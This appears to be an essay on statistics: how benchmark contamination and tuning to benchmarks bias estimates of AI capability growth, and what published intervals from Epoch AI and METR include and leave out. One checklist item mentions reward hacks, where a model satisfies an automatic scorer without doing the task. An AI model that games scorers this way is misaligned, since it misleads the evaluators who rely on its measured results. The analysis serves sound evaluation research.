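# Carrying contamination uncertainty into confidence intervals on AI capability growth rates

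## How contamination biases a measured growth rate

Researchers often summarize progress in artificial intelligence as a yearly growth rate, or as the time in which some measure of ability doubles, and they usually report an interval to show how uncertain the estimate is. They calculate the estimate and its interval from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks given to many AI models and marked in the same way, usually as a percentage correct. A score is a fair measure of ability only if the questions are new to the model. But developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where test questions also circulate. *Contamination* means that test questions, their answers or close variants have reached a model's training data, so that its score overstates its ability on new questions.

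A growth rate is less sensitive to contamination than a comparison of two models, because contamination that raises old and new models' scores equally does not change the trend. But when newer models gain more from contamination than older ones, the apparent rate of progress diverges from actual progress in the underlying skill (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *The Benchmark Ceiling*). The measured rate is then too high by an amount nobody knows exactly, and the usual confidence interval does not account for this error.

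### Sampling error and systematic error

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study, if the procedure's assumptions hold. A *credible interval* is the Bayesian counterpart. The analyst starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, updates it on the data, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of data from the AI evaluation group METR, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Its author adds that the interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats the times that humans needed for each task as known when they are estimates. Both kinds of interval account for only the uncertainties included in the calculation.

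Confidence intervals nearly always include *sampling error*, the uncertainty from having a finite set of models, tasks and attempts. It shrinks as data accumulate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the upper confidence bound on the ability of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval is still very wide, but adding more tasks would narrow it further.

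*Systematic error* pushes results in one direction however much data there is. Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as the sum of three parts: the model's true quality, a systematic bias, and noise that grows as the benchmark becomes less able to distinguish models. The bias includes contamination and deliberate tuning to a test's format or scoring. Better benchmarks shrink the noise in their formula but not the bias, so an interval that reflects only noise can be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

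A systematic error biases a trend only if the error changes over time. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested what would happen if those human times were systematically off by about as much as individual people differ from one another. The measured task lengths moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because the error shifted old and new models together. ErnestScribbler could not test one other bias but thought it might change the doubling time. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and because those tasks matter more for newer models, the resulting error would not shift all models alike.

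The other case is a modelling mistake that METR corrected in March. The correction lowered the results of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026), so the mistake had changed the slope of the trend line. Contamination may or may not change the slope, and working out when it does requires the model that converts scores into a growth rate.

### From benchmark scores to a capability score

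Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks for long trends. Within months or a few years the best models score close to 100%, and from then on the benchmark cannot register improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one common scale. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their model has one equation:

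score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the *capability score*, a single number for each AI model, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores σ(1), or 73%, and a model one unit above scores 88%.

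Early models have scores on easy benchmarks and recent ones on hard benchmarks, but enough models have scores on both for the fit to estimate how far apart the two sets are in difficulty. Because the fit depends on this overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

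The *measured growth rate* is the slope of a straight line fitted to these capability scores against release date. Ho and colleagues fit the line only to frontier models, those with the highest estimated capability when released. The equation does not include time, so a steady rise in C is a finding rather than an assumption.

### What inflation does to one capability score

Contamination enters the equation most simply on the *logit* scale. The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), the inverse of the logistic curve, and it turns the equation into a straight line: logit(score) = α(C − D). Now add an *inflation term* δ, the amount by which a model's score on one benchmark exceeds what its capability alone would give:

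logit(score) = α(C − D) + δ

Each pair of model and benchmark has its own δ. A δ of 0.4 lifts a score of 50% to 60%. The same δ has less effect near the top of the range, where it lifts a score of 90% to about 93%.

An analyst who does not know about δ will attribute the whole score to capability. Hold the benchmark parameters α and D fixed for the moment, and let the analyst estimate a model's capability by least squares, which means choosing the value Ĉ that makes the sum of squared gaps between observed and predicted logits as small as possible. The gap on each benchmark is

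α(C − D) + δ − α(Ĉ − D) = α(C − Ĉ) + δ

Squaring these gaps, adding them up over the benchmarks and setting the derivative with respect to Ĉ to zero gives

Σ α(α(C − Ĉ) + δ) = 0, and therefore Ĉ − C = Σαδ / Σα²

The right-hand side is the bias in the capability score. It is the average of δ/α over the benchmarks, weighted by α², so benchmarks with steep slopes dominate.

Suppose a model has scores on four benchmarks, each with a slope of 2, and contamination adds 0.4 to the logit on one of them. The bias is (2 × 0.4)/(4 × 4) = 0.05 capability units. If contamination adds the same amount on all four, the bias is 0.2. That is as large as the spread among the ten best models in the data of Ho and colleagues, and it exceeds four months of progress at the rate they measured.

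Unlike this calculation, their actual fit used the raw scores instead of the logits, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values. The formula still holds to a first approximation, except that each benchmark's terms in both sums are multiplied by (s(1 − s))², where s is the predicted score. A benchmark with a predicted score of 95% then counts about 28 times less than one with a predicted score of 50%. A leaked benchmark that is almost saturated therefore adds little bias compared with one in the middle of its range.

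The gap between a model's actual and predicted scores is not a reliable measure of δ, because it can have causes other than contamination. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests the understanding of images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code than for images. A single number per model cannot represent such specialisation, so real strength in coding and leaked coding questions both show up as a higher coding score than predicted. Epoch AI, which now publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that its index overestimates some models as a result.

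### Which inflation changes the growth rate

Most of the inflation one might worry about drops out of a trend.

Take first a benchmark that has leaked so widely that every model gains the same amount δ on it. The equation can then be rearranged:

α(C − D) + δ = α(C − (D − δ/α))

The contaminated benchmark's scores are identical to those of a clean benchmark with the lower difficulty D − δ/α. When the analyst estimates difficulties and capabilities together, as Ho and colleagues do, the fit assigns the benchmark that lower difficulty and does not change the capability scores. If the benchmark anchors the scale, all capability scores shift by the same amount, so the slope of a line fitted to them does not change.

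Next suppose that inflation differs between benchmarks and between models, but that its effect on capability scores averages the same in every year. Write B for the bias of a model's capability score, so that Ĉ = C + B. The least-squares slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes:

slope of Ĉ against date = slope of C against date + slope of B against date

If B has no trend, the last term is zero, and the measured growth rate will be right even if all the models are badly overrated.

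What remains is the case in which B changes with release date. Its slope is the *contamination drift*, κ, the yearly increase in the average inflation of capability scores. Hence

measured rate = true rate + κ

Two models released two years apart are enough to illustrate the bias. In each row below, their true capabilities are 1.80 and 2.80, so the true growth rate is 0.50 units a year.

| Inflation of the older model | Inflation of the newer model | Estimated capabilities | Measured rate | κ |
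|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 and 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.90 and 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 and 2.90 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The first row has the most total contamination but no error in the rate. The last row has a negative κ, which could happen in practice. If the questions used in 2024 had leaked and evaluators have since replaced them with fresh questions of the same known difficulty, then older models' scores are inflated more than newer models' scores, and the measured rate is too low. Developers would also lower κ by filtering test questions out of their training data more carefully than they used to. Keeping a benchmark in use would raise κ, because its questions have more time to spread and developers have more reason to tune for it. The algebra doesn't determine the sign of κ, so finding it requires evidence about actual models.

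Fresh benchmarks protect a trend less than one might expect. Suppose evaluators have run older models on benchmarks A and B, and newer models on B and a new benchmark N, all with the same slope α. Contamination inflates the newer models' results on B by δ but does not affect their results on N. If the benchmark difficulties were known, the clean scores on N would halve the bias. But the fit has to estimate N's difficulty from the newer models alone, so it can raise that difficulty until N agrees with the inflated results on B. The newer models' estimated capabilities are then too high by the full δ/α, just as they would be without N. N reduces the bias only if evaluators also run older models on it.

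Restricting the analysis to frontier models can also bias the growth rate. Frontier models are those with the highest *estimated* capability, so a model can qualify partly because its estimate is more inflated than its rivals'. This extra inflation cancels out of the growth rate if it is constant over time, but contributes to κ if it grows. It might grow, for instance, if more developers compete for the top place each year, making the winner a more extreme case.

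If inflation, measured in capability units, rises at the same pace on every benchmark, the scores are identical to those that faster progress would produce on clean benchmarks. Neither a better fit nor more scores can distinguish the two cases. Evidence on κ has to come from elsewhere, such as comparisons between scores on public questions and on new ones of equal difficulty.

### A running example: 0.55 units a year

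Ho and colleagues report that frontier models improve by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This rate is a good running example because the same paper also gives the scale and a conversion into more familiar units.

The published interval is slightly lopsided, reaching 0.10 below the estimate and 0.12 above it. Treating it as symmetric simplifies the arithmetic and loses little accuracy. A symmetric 95% interval from a normal distribution extends 1.96 standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error) to each side, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors. Dividing the published width of 0.22 by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.056, and the symmetric interval runs from 0.44 to 0.66.

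Few readers have a feeling for capability units, so Ho and colleagues also translate them into time horizons. The 50% time horizon, in the definition of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model has an even chance of success. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks of known length, fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, and reads off the length where the curve crosses 50%. Ho and colleagues matched these horizons to their own capability scores, fitting a line on about 60% of the models that had both and keeping the rest for validation. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was

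time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

*Doubling time* is the number of months in which this horizon doubles. If capability grows by r units a year, the horizon gets multiplied by exp(3.69r) each year, and it doubles in ln 2/(3.69r) years. In months:

doubling time = 12 × 0.693/(3.69r) = 2.254/r

For r = 0.55 this gives 4.1 months, and the ends of the symmetric interval give 3.4 and 5.1. Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in the main text but calculate about 4 in a footnote, the same way as here. The footnote matches the formula, so 4.1 is the figure to use.

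The doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a symmetric interval for the rate gives an asymmetric one for the doubling time, extending 0.7 months below the estimate and 1.0 above. Contamination drift also has a nonlinear effect on the doubling time. If κ were 0.05, the true rate would be 0.50 and the doubling time 4.5 months. Raising κ by another 0.05 would add half a month, and each further increase of that size would add more than the one before.

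The example treats the map from capability to horizon as fixed, which is a significant simplification. The map's R² is 0.85, so capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but individual models can fall well off the line. The map predicts a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, which has a capability score of 2.65, while METR measured roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes. An error in the map's slope of 3.69 would change the doubling time, but an error in its constant of −4.58 would not, because the constant cancels from the doubling time just as constant inflation cancels from the growth rate.

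One slope may not fit the whole range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Increasing an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slope fitted across both ranges probably overstates how fast horizons grow per unit of capability beyond 30 minutes.

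The corrected doubling time assumes a fixed map from capability scores to horizons. METR measures horizons directly on its own tasks, so removing the inflation from the capability scores and refitting the map to the same horizons would give a steeper slope, which would cancel much of the correction. The doubling time here is therefore best read as the capability growth rate in units that are easier to interpret, not as an independent measurement of how fast METR's horizons grow. Contamination in the capability scores directly affects it.

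### How the example compares with newer rates

The rate of 0.55 describes data up to late 2025, but progress over that period was uneven. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the bend came in April 2024, and the rate rose from 0.35 units a year before it to 0.69 after.

Epoch AI's newest published growth rate is for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach with different units. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability have advanced by 6 points a year. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so 14 points a year is roughly 0.59 units a year, which gives a doubling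 time of 3.8 months. When the index launched, Epoch AI offered a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, which gives 4.3 months. Both conversions are rough, and both results are close to the example.

Progress since then looks faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Extending the September trend line to that week gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval that reaches about 174 at its upper end. The record in June was 162.5, so the frontier moved by more than 11 points in five months, about twice the pace of the trend. (Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so scores from different months are not strictly on one scale.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment from the same month, which found that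 capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

It is unclear how firmly any of these rates can be stated. In an earlier report on whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI found a trend two to three times faster for reasoning models on three of four measures and no acceleration on the fourth. It concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

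A forecaster working today should therefore replace 0.55 and its standard error with current figures. The relation between measured rate, true rate and κ still holds, but the value of κ may have changed. A drift of 0.05 units a year is 9% of a measured rate of 0.55 and under 5% of one twice as large, so a given drift is a smaller share of a faster measured rate. If part of the acceleration is itself inflation, though, the drift has also grown, and its share may not have fallen.

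## What published intervals include and leave out

Before widening a published interval to allow for contamination drift, a forecaster needs to know which uncertainties the interval already includes. These differ between Epoch AI's index, the growth rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, and METR's time horizons.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI fits the same logistic equation as Ho and colleagues, but uses Bayesian methods. Its priors for capability and difficulty are flat, so nearly all the information comes from the scores. The fit produces thousands of *posterior draws*, each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's index is the average of its capability over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval is 1.19 times as wide as a 90% one.

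The equation gives an expected score, μ, and real scores scatter around it. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1, and sets its standard deviation to

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%. At 90% the noise is 0.6 times as large. The fit estimates a separate σ_b for every benchmark, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the results. The interval therefore includes noise in the scores and the resulting uncertainty about difficulties and slopes.

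Epoch AI's published interval doesn't account for inflated scores. Epoch AI acknowledges this kind of bias in its FAQ, but the fitted equation has no δ term for it, so any inflation is absorbed by the other parameters. Suppose leaked questions raise one model's score on one benchmark from 50% to 60%, which is a δ of 0.4. The prior for a typical σ_b is centered on 0.1, so the extra ten percentage points are one standard deviation and look like ordinary noise. If this happens often, σ_b rises and the intervals widen a little.

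Now suppose the same model gains 0.4 on every benchmark. Its scores are still consistent with one another, so the fit raises its estimated capability, and the interval moves up without widening to reflect the error. The size of the shift depends on the benchmarks' slopes. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.21 per index point for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A δ of 0.4 raises the estimate by 0.4/0.21 = 1.9 points on benchmarks with slopes like ARC-AGI's and by 0.4/0.08 = 5 points on benchmarks with slopes like WeirdML's. Five points is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

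Selective reporting is another source of bias, because developers may publish only their most flattering results. Epoch AI counters this by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether they are good or bad. These measures should reduce the bias, but the interval does not account for whatever remains.

The two anchor models need separate treatment because their published scores have no uncertainty, even though nobody knows their capabilities exactly. Epoch AI fits everything on a raw scale, then shifts and stretches each posterior draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. This rescaling transfers the anchors' uncertainty to the other models. Suppose one draw puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.8, GPT-5 at 2.6 and a newer model at 3.0 on the raw scale. The newer model's index is then 130 + 20 × 1.2/0.8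 = 160. If another draw puts GPT-5 at 2.7 and leaves the other two unchanged, the newer model's index is 130 + 20 × 1.2/0.9 ≈ 157.

Inflation in an anchor has the same effect. If 0.1 of GPT-5's 2.7 is inflation and the newer model has none, the newer model gets 157 instead of 160, so a contaminated anchor makes clean later models look weaker. If inflation instead grows in proportion to capability, it cancels out of the index. The newer model would then have 0.15 of inflation and an index of 130 + 20 × 1.35/0.9 = 160, the same as with no contamination. The growth rate in points would be unchanged, but the growth rate in raw capability would be too high. An analyst who wants to subtract a drift should therefore do so on the raw scale, before the anchors fix the units.

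Each of these intervals describes a single model. To get an interval for a growth rate, an analyst can fit a line to the frontier models in each posterior draw and use the spread of the slopes, which reflects the noise in the scores. But the statistical model that produces the draws doesn't include inflation, so the spread doesn't account for drift either.

### The regression interval of Ho and colleagues

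Ho and colleagues first estimated capabilities and then fitted a line through the frontier models. Their interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year belongs to the second step and reflects how precisely a set of scattered points determines the slope of a line. In the textbook formula, the standard error of a slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date, t̄ is the average release date, and s is the typical vertical distance between the models and the line. Tighter scatter, more models or a longer period all make the interval narrower.

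Inflation can affect this width only through s. The bias in the capability scores consists of a part that rises steadily by κ a year and an irregular remainder. The remainder pushes individual models off the line, which increases s and widens the interval. The steady part tilts the line without moving the models further from it, so it doesn't widen the interval. If κ were 0.15, the true rate would be 0.40, which is below the entire published interval.

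The regression treats the capability scores as exact, but its confidence interval still reflects errors that differ from model to model, because these add to the scatter. It leaves out errors that models share, such as when a misjudged benchmark difficulty affects all the recent models. Ho and colleagues show error bars for individual scores, but these mark how far one model's capability can move before the fit's total error rises by 5%. They have no probability attached, so an analyst can't simply combine them with the standard error of the slope.

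The choice of period makes a larger difference. The main analysis starts in 2023 because the data contain only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022. When Ho and colleagues included the earlier models, the rate fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, and the doubling time rose from 4.1 months to 5.4. This interval barely overlaps with the one from the main analysis. Each interval reflects the scatter within its own period but not the doubt about which period to use.

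Other choices mattered less. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale, or how many benchmarks a model must have been evaluated on, made little difference to the estimated capabilities. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve.

### Why dropping benchmarks at random does not reveal drift

Ho and colleagues also tested how much the rate depends on which benchmarks are included. They refitted the model and the trend 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the benchmark set. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64.

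This check makes it less likely that a few leaked benchmarks produced much of the growth. If they had, some of the 100 selections would have left out most of them, and the rate should have fallen. The check cannot detect inflation that grows on most benchmarks at once.

Suppose the overall growth rate is the average of the rates on ten benchmarks, although a real fit would weight them unequally. The true rate is 0.45. If inflation adds 0.10 a year on every benchmark, each shows 0.55, and refitting on any subset gives the same wrong rate.

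If inflation instead adds 0.20 a year on five benchmarks and nothing on the other five, the overall rate is again 0.55. There are 252 ways to keep five of the ten, and 250 of them give a rate between 0.49 and 0.61. Keeping only the contaminated benchmarks gives 0.65, and keeping only the clean ones gives the true rate of 0.45. A hundred random draws would probably miss the clean set, and an analyst who did draw it would see only the lowest of a hundred results, with no reason to prefer it to the rest.

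Randomly dropping benchmarks and refitting measures how much the benchmarks differ from one another. Drift that varies across benchmarks widens the spread of the refits but leaves them centered on the inflated average, and drift common to all benchmarks does not change the spread. To find drift, an analyst has to split the benchmarks by something related to contamination. Ho and colleagues also tried this, separating the benchmarks whose results developers publish from the others.

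The random check is also limited because some of the benchmarks are closely related. FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME all test mathematics. If developers tune their models for mathematics, dropping one of the three doesn't remove the effect on the other two. Resampling whole groups of related benchmarks would be a more demanding check, and METR's method does this with tasks.

### METR's bootstrap

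METR calculates its intervals with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new datasets from the existing one. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model, the procedure draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each chosen family and the model's attempts at each chosen task, refits the success curve and records the time horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons forms the interval. Drawing families first matters because a model that can solve one task in a family can often solve the others, so the 230 tasks provide less evidence than 230 unrelated ones would.

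The published intervals are wide. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, writing about its limitations for METR, had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so part of the error cancels.

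In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 by 40% on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling.

The interval for the trend also narrowed, but its center moved. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161) with the new suite, so the estimated growth rate rose by 26%. METR attributes the change to shifts at both ends of the trend. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

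The new estimate lies inside the old interval, but the 34-day shift is more surprising than that suggests. METR points out that the old interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks were the same in both versions. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the two versions measure slightly different trends. A bootstrap resamples only the existing tasks, so its interval does not account for a change in the kind of task.

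### METR's own list of uncertainties

In March 2026, METR listed the sources of uncertainty it considered most important and estimated the effect of each. The effects below are on the 50% time horizon.

| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve relating task length to success | No | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
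| Including public tasks or only private ones | No | Small for most models; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 with private tasks only |
| Noise in the human task times | No | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models; anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| More complex statistical models | No | Unclear; unlikely to fall outside the interval |

METR regards the first row as the largest source of uncertainty, and most of the reasonable alternatives it tried produced horizons within the published intervals. This is only partly reassuring for a trend, because the omitted effects mostly lower the horizons of recent models and so affect the slope as well as the level.

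In version 1.1, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.5 doublings. Lowering only the newer horizon by 35% removes 0.6 of a doubling, which makes the doubling time roughly 11% longer, about 145 days instead of 131. That is still inside the interval of 107 to 161 days, but nearly halfway from the estimate to the upper bound. The effect is limited because the horizons span such a wide range, and the same error would have a larger effect over a shorter period with fewer doublings.

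Fitting a logistic curve can make a model's estimated time horizon fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy, and the curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The bootstrap fits a logistic curve to every resample, so the interval does not show how much the estimate depends on that choice.

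For the same reason, the intervals did not reflect the mistake that METR corrected in March. The fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Every resample used the same penalty, so resampling could not have exposed the error. Resampling cannot expose an unmodelled contamination drift either, and unlike the penalty, the drift cannot be removed by correcting a line of code.

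Some of the omitted uncertainties can go into the interval once someone has the data. ErnestScribbler did this for the human task times, including the uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and rough guesses, which made the intervals for the models' horizons 14% wider. Human times remain a weak point for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. For the issue in the table's last row, Fithian's more flexible model of task difficulty performed better in cross-validation.

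The bootstrap handles contamination much as random subsets of benchmarks do. If a model had seen the solutions to a few tasks, some resamples would omit those tasks and the interval would widen. A broader advantage would be present in every resample, so the interval would not reflect it. According to the co-author writing for METR, such an advantage could arise because developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. METR's tasks are of that kind, which makes it hard to build tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which guards against leaked solutions but not against training on similar tasks.

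### METR's latest figures

The version 1.1 estimate is 131 days, or 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months. The running example gives 4.1 months, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.1. The two agree partly because Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to METR's horizons.

For models released since 2024, METR gives a shorter doubling time of 89 days, without an interval. METR's November estimate of the recent speed-up is less precise. Mowshowitz summarizes it as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so its upper end is 2.3 times its lower end, compared with 1.5 times for the doubling-time interval. Some of the extra width is expected because a ratio of two rates is harder to estimate than one rate.

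The tasks are also too short to measure the newest models well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, which in March contained no task longer than 30 hours. Beyond that range, a model's estimated horizon depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, which the bootstrap holds fixed. The interval is therefore likely to understate uncertainty most for the newest models, which have the most influence on estimates of a recent trend.

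### A checklist for any published rate

Three questions are enough to take most intervals apart.

1. What did the analysts resample or treat as random? The methods section will mention a bootstrap, a likelihood or a standard error. Find the unit as well, which may be models, benchmarks, tasks or attempts. Only differences between those units can widen the interval.
2. What did they hold fixed? Common examples are the start date, the shape of the curve, the human task times and the rules for excluding models. Decisions about scoring belong here too. METR reviews suspicious runs for *reward hacks*, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended, and changes some scores by hand before it runs the analysis. Robustness checks usually vary such choices one at a time, so look for them in the appendix and compare each shift with the width of the main interval.
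3. What did they assume to be zero? This is the hardest to find, because a quantity assumed to be zero often has no symbol in the equations. It helps to write down a list of possible biases before reading the method and then to look for each of them in the model.

For each item under the second and third questions, it helps to check whether the error could change with release date. For example, METR's curve doesn't account for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats this as a shift in the level of all horizons, which moves forecasts by no more than about a year.

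The running example assumes that the scatter of frontier models around the line is random, that the start date and the conversion to time horizons are fixed, and that κ is zero. The interval of 0.44 to 0.66 units a year is therefore an interval for the true rate plus κ. Getting an interval for the true rate alone requires a range of plausible values for κ.

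## Estimating the contamination term and its own error

Researchers can't observe κ directly, but they can measure a *gap*, the difference between a model's results on questions it may have seen and its results on comparison questions it probably hasn't. Because κ is a rate of change and a gap is a difference at one moment, estimating κ from gaps requires further assumptions.

### From a gap to a yearly drift

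Suppose an analyst estimates each model's capability twice, once from exposed benchmarks and once from comparison benchmarks. True capability is the same in both estimates, so it cancels from the difference. The difference is therefore the inflation in the exposed estimate minus the inflation in the comparison estimate, plus noise.

If the two kinds of inflation grow by κ_E and κ_C a year, the gap grows by κ_E − κ_C a year. The overall capability score draws on both sets of benchmarks. Let w be the weight of the exposed ones. Then

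κ = wκ_E + (1 − w)κ_C = κ_C + w × (yearly growth of the gap)

A single measurement of the gap supplies none of the terms on the right. A gap of 0.12 capability units today is compatible with very different histories:

| Gap two years ago | Gap today | Yearly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.04 |

With two measurements, T years apart, the growth is the difference between the gaps divided by T. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the growth is

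√(SE₁² + SE₂²) / T

Two gaps measured two years apart, each with a standard error of 0.10, give a standard error of 0.07 for the gap's yearly growth. An analyst who has only the later gap can assume that the earlier one was exactly zero, which lowers the calculated standard error to 0.05. The reduction comes from the assumption, since the analyst has less data.

A better design would compute the gap for each model and regress it on release date. The slope estimates κ_E − κ_C, and the regression also gives its standard error. The best-known tests were designed to detect whether there is any gaming at all, so a forecaster has to adapt them to estimate the slope.

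### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues tested whether models look more capable on benchmarks that developers care about. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight AI developers had publicly reported a score on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. They then compared the nine remaining reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.

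Fitting the two sets separately puts them on different scales, so they need a benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues anchored the scales by putting one benchmark in both sets, estimated every model's capability from each set, and repeated this with different anchors. On average, estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported set. They describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, a conversion that matches the faster rate they found after April 2024. At 0.55 units a year, the same difference is about 2.6 months of progress.

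Ho and colleagues ran a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the gap. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal sets 100 times, refitting the model and recording the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that gave a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across the anchors and averaged 0.22, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

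The p-value also gives a rough standard error. If the gaps from random splits are normally distributed, a two-sided p-value of 0.22 means that the observed gap is 1.23 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.12/1.23 = 0.10. A one-sided p-value of 0.22 corresponds to only 0.77 standard errors, which gives a standard error of 0.16. Ho and colleagues don't specify which kind they used. The 0.22 is also an average of p-values, which isn't strictly a p-value, and the two-sided calculation gives standard errors from 0.07 to 0.13 over the full range of those p-values.

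Their definition of "optimized-for" depends on whether a benchmark's scores are reported, not on whether its questions leaked. FrontierMath counts as reported, although their data uses a private set of questions. A positive gap could therefore come from leaked questions, training aimed at a benchmark, or developers choosing which scores to publish. It could also arise if the reported benchmarks happen to test skills that recent models are good at.

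Because the anchoring fit absorbs any gain that all models share, a gap of 0.12 must come from gains that differ between models, or from noise. But the test can miss drift. If newer models gained more, the fit would still line up the two scales on the models that have anchor scores. If those models are typical in age, older models would look too weak on the reported set and newer ones too strong, and these errors would offset each other in the average over all models.

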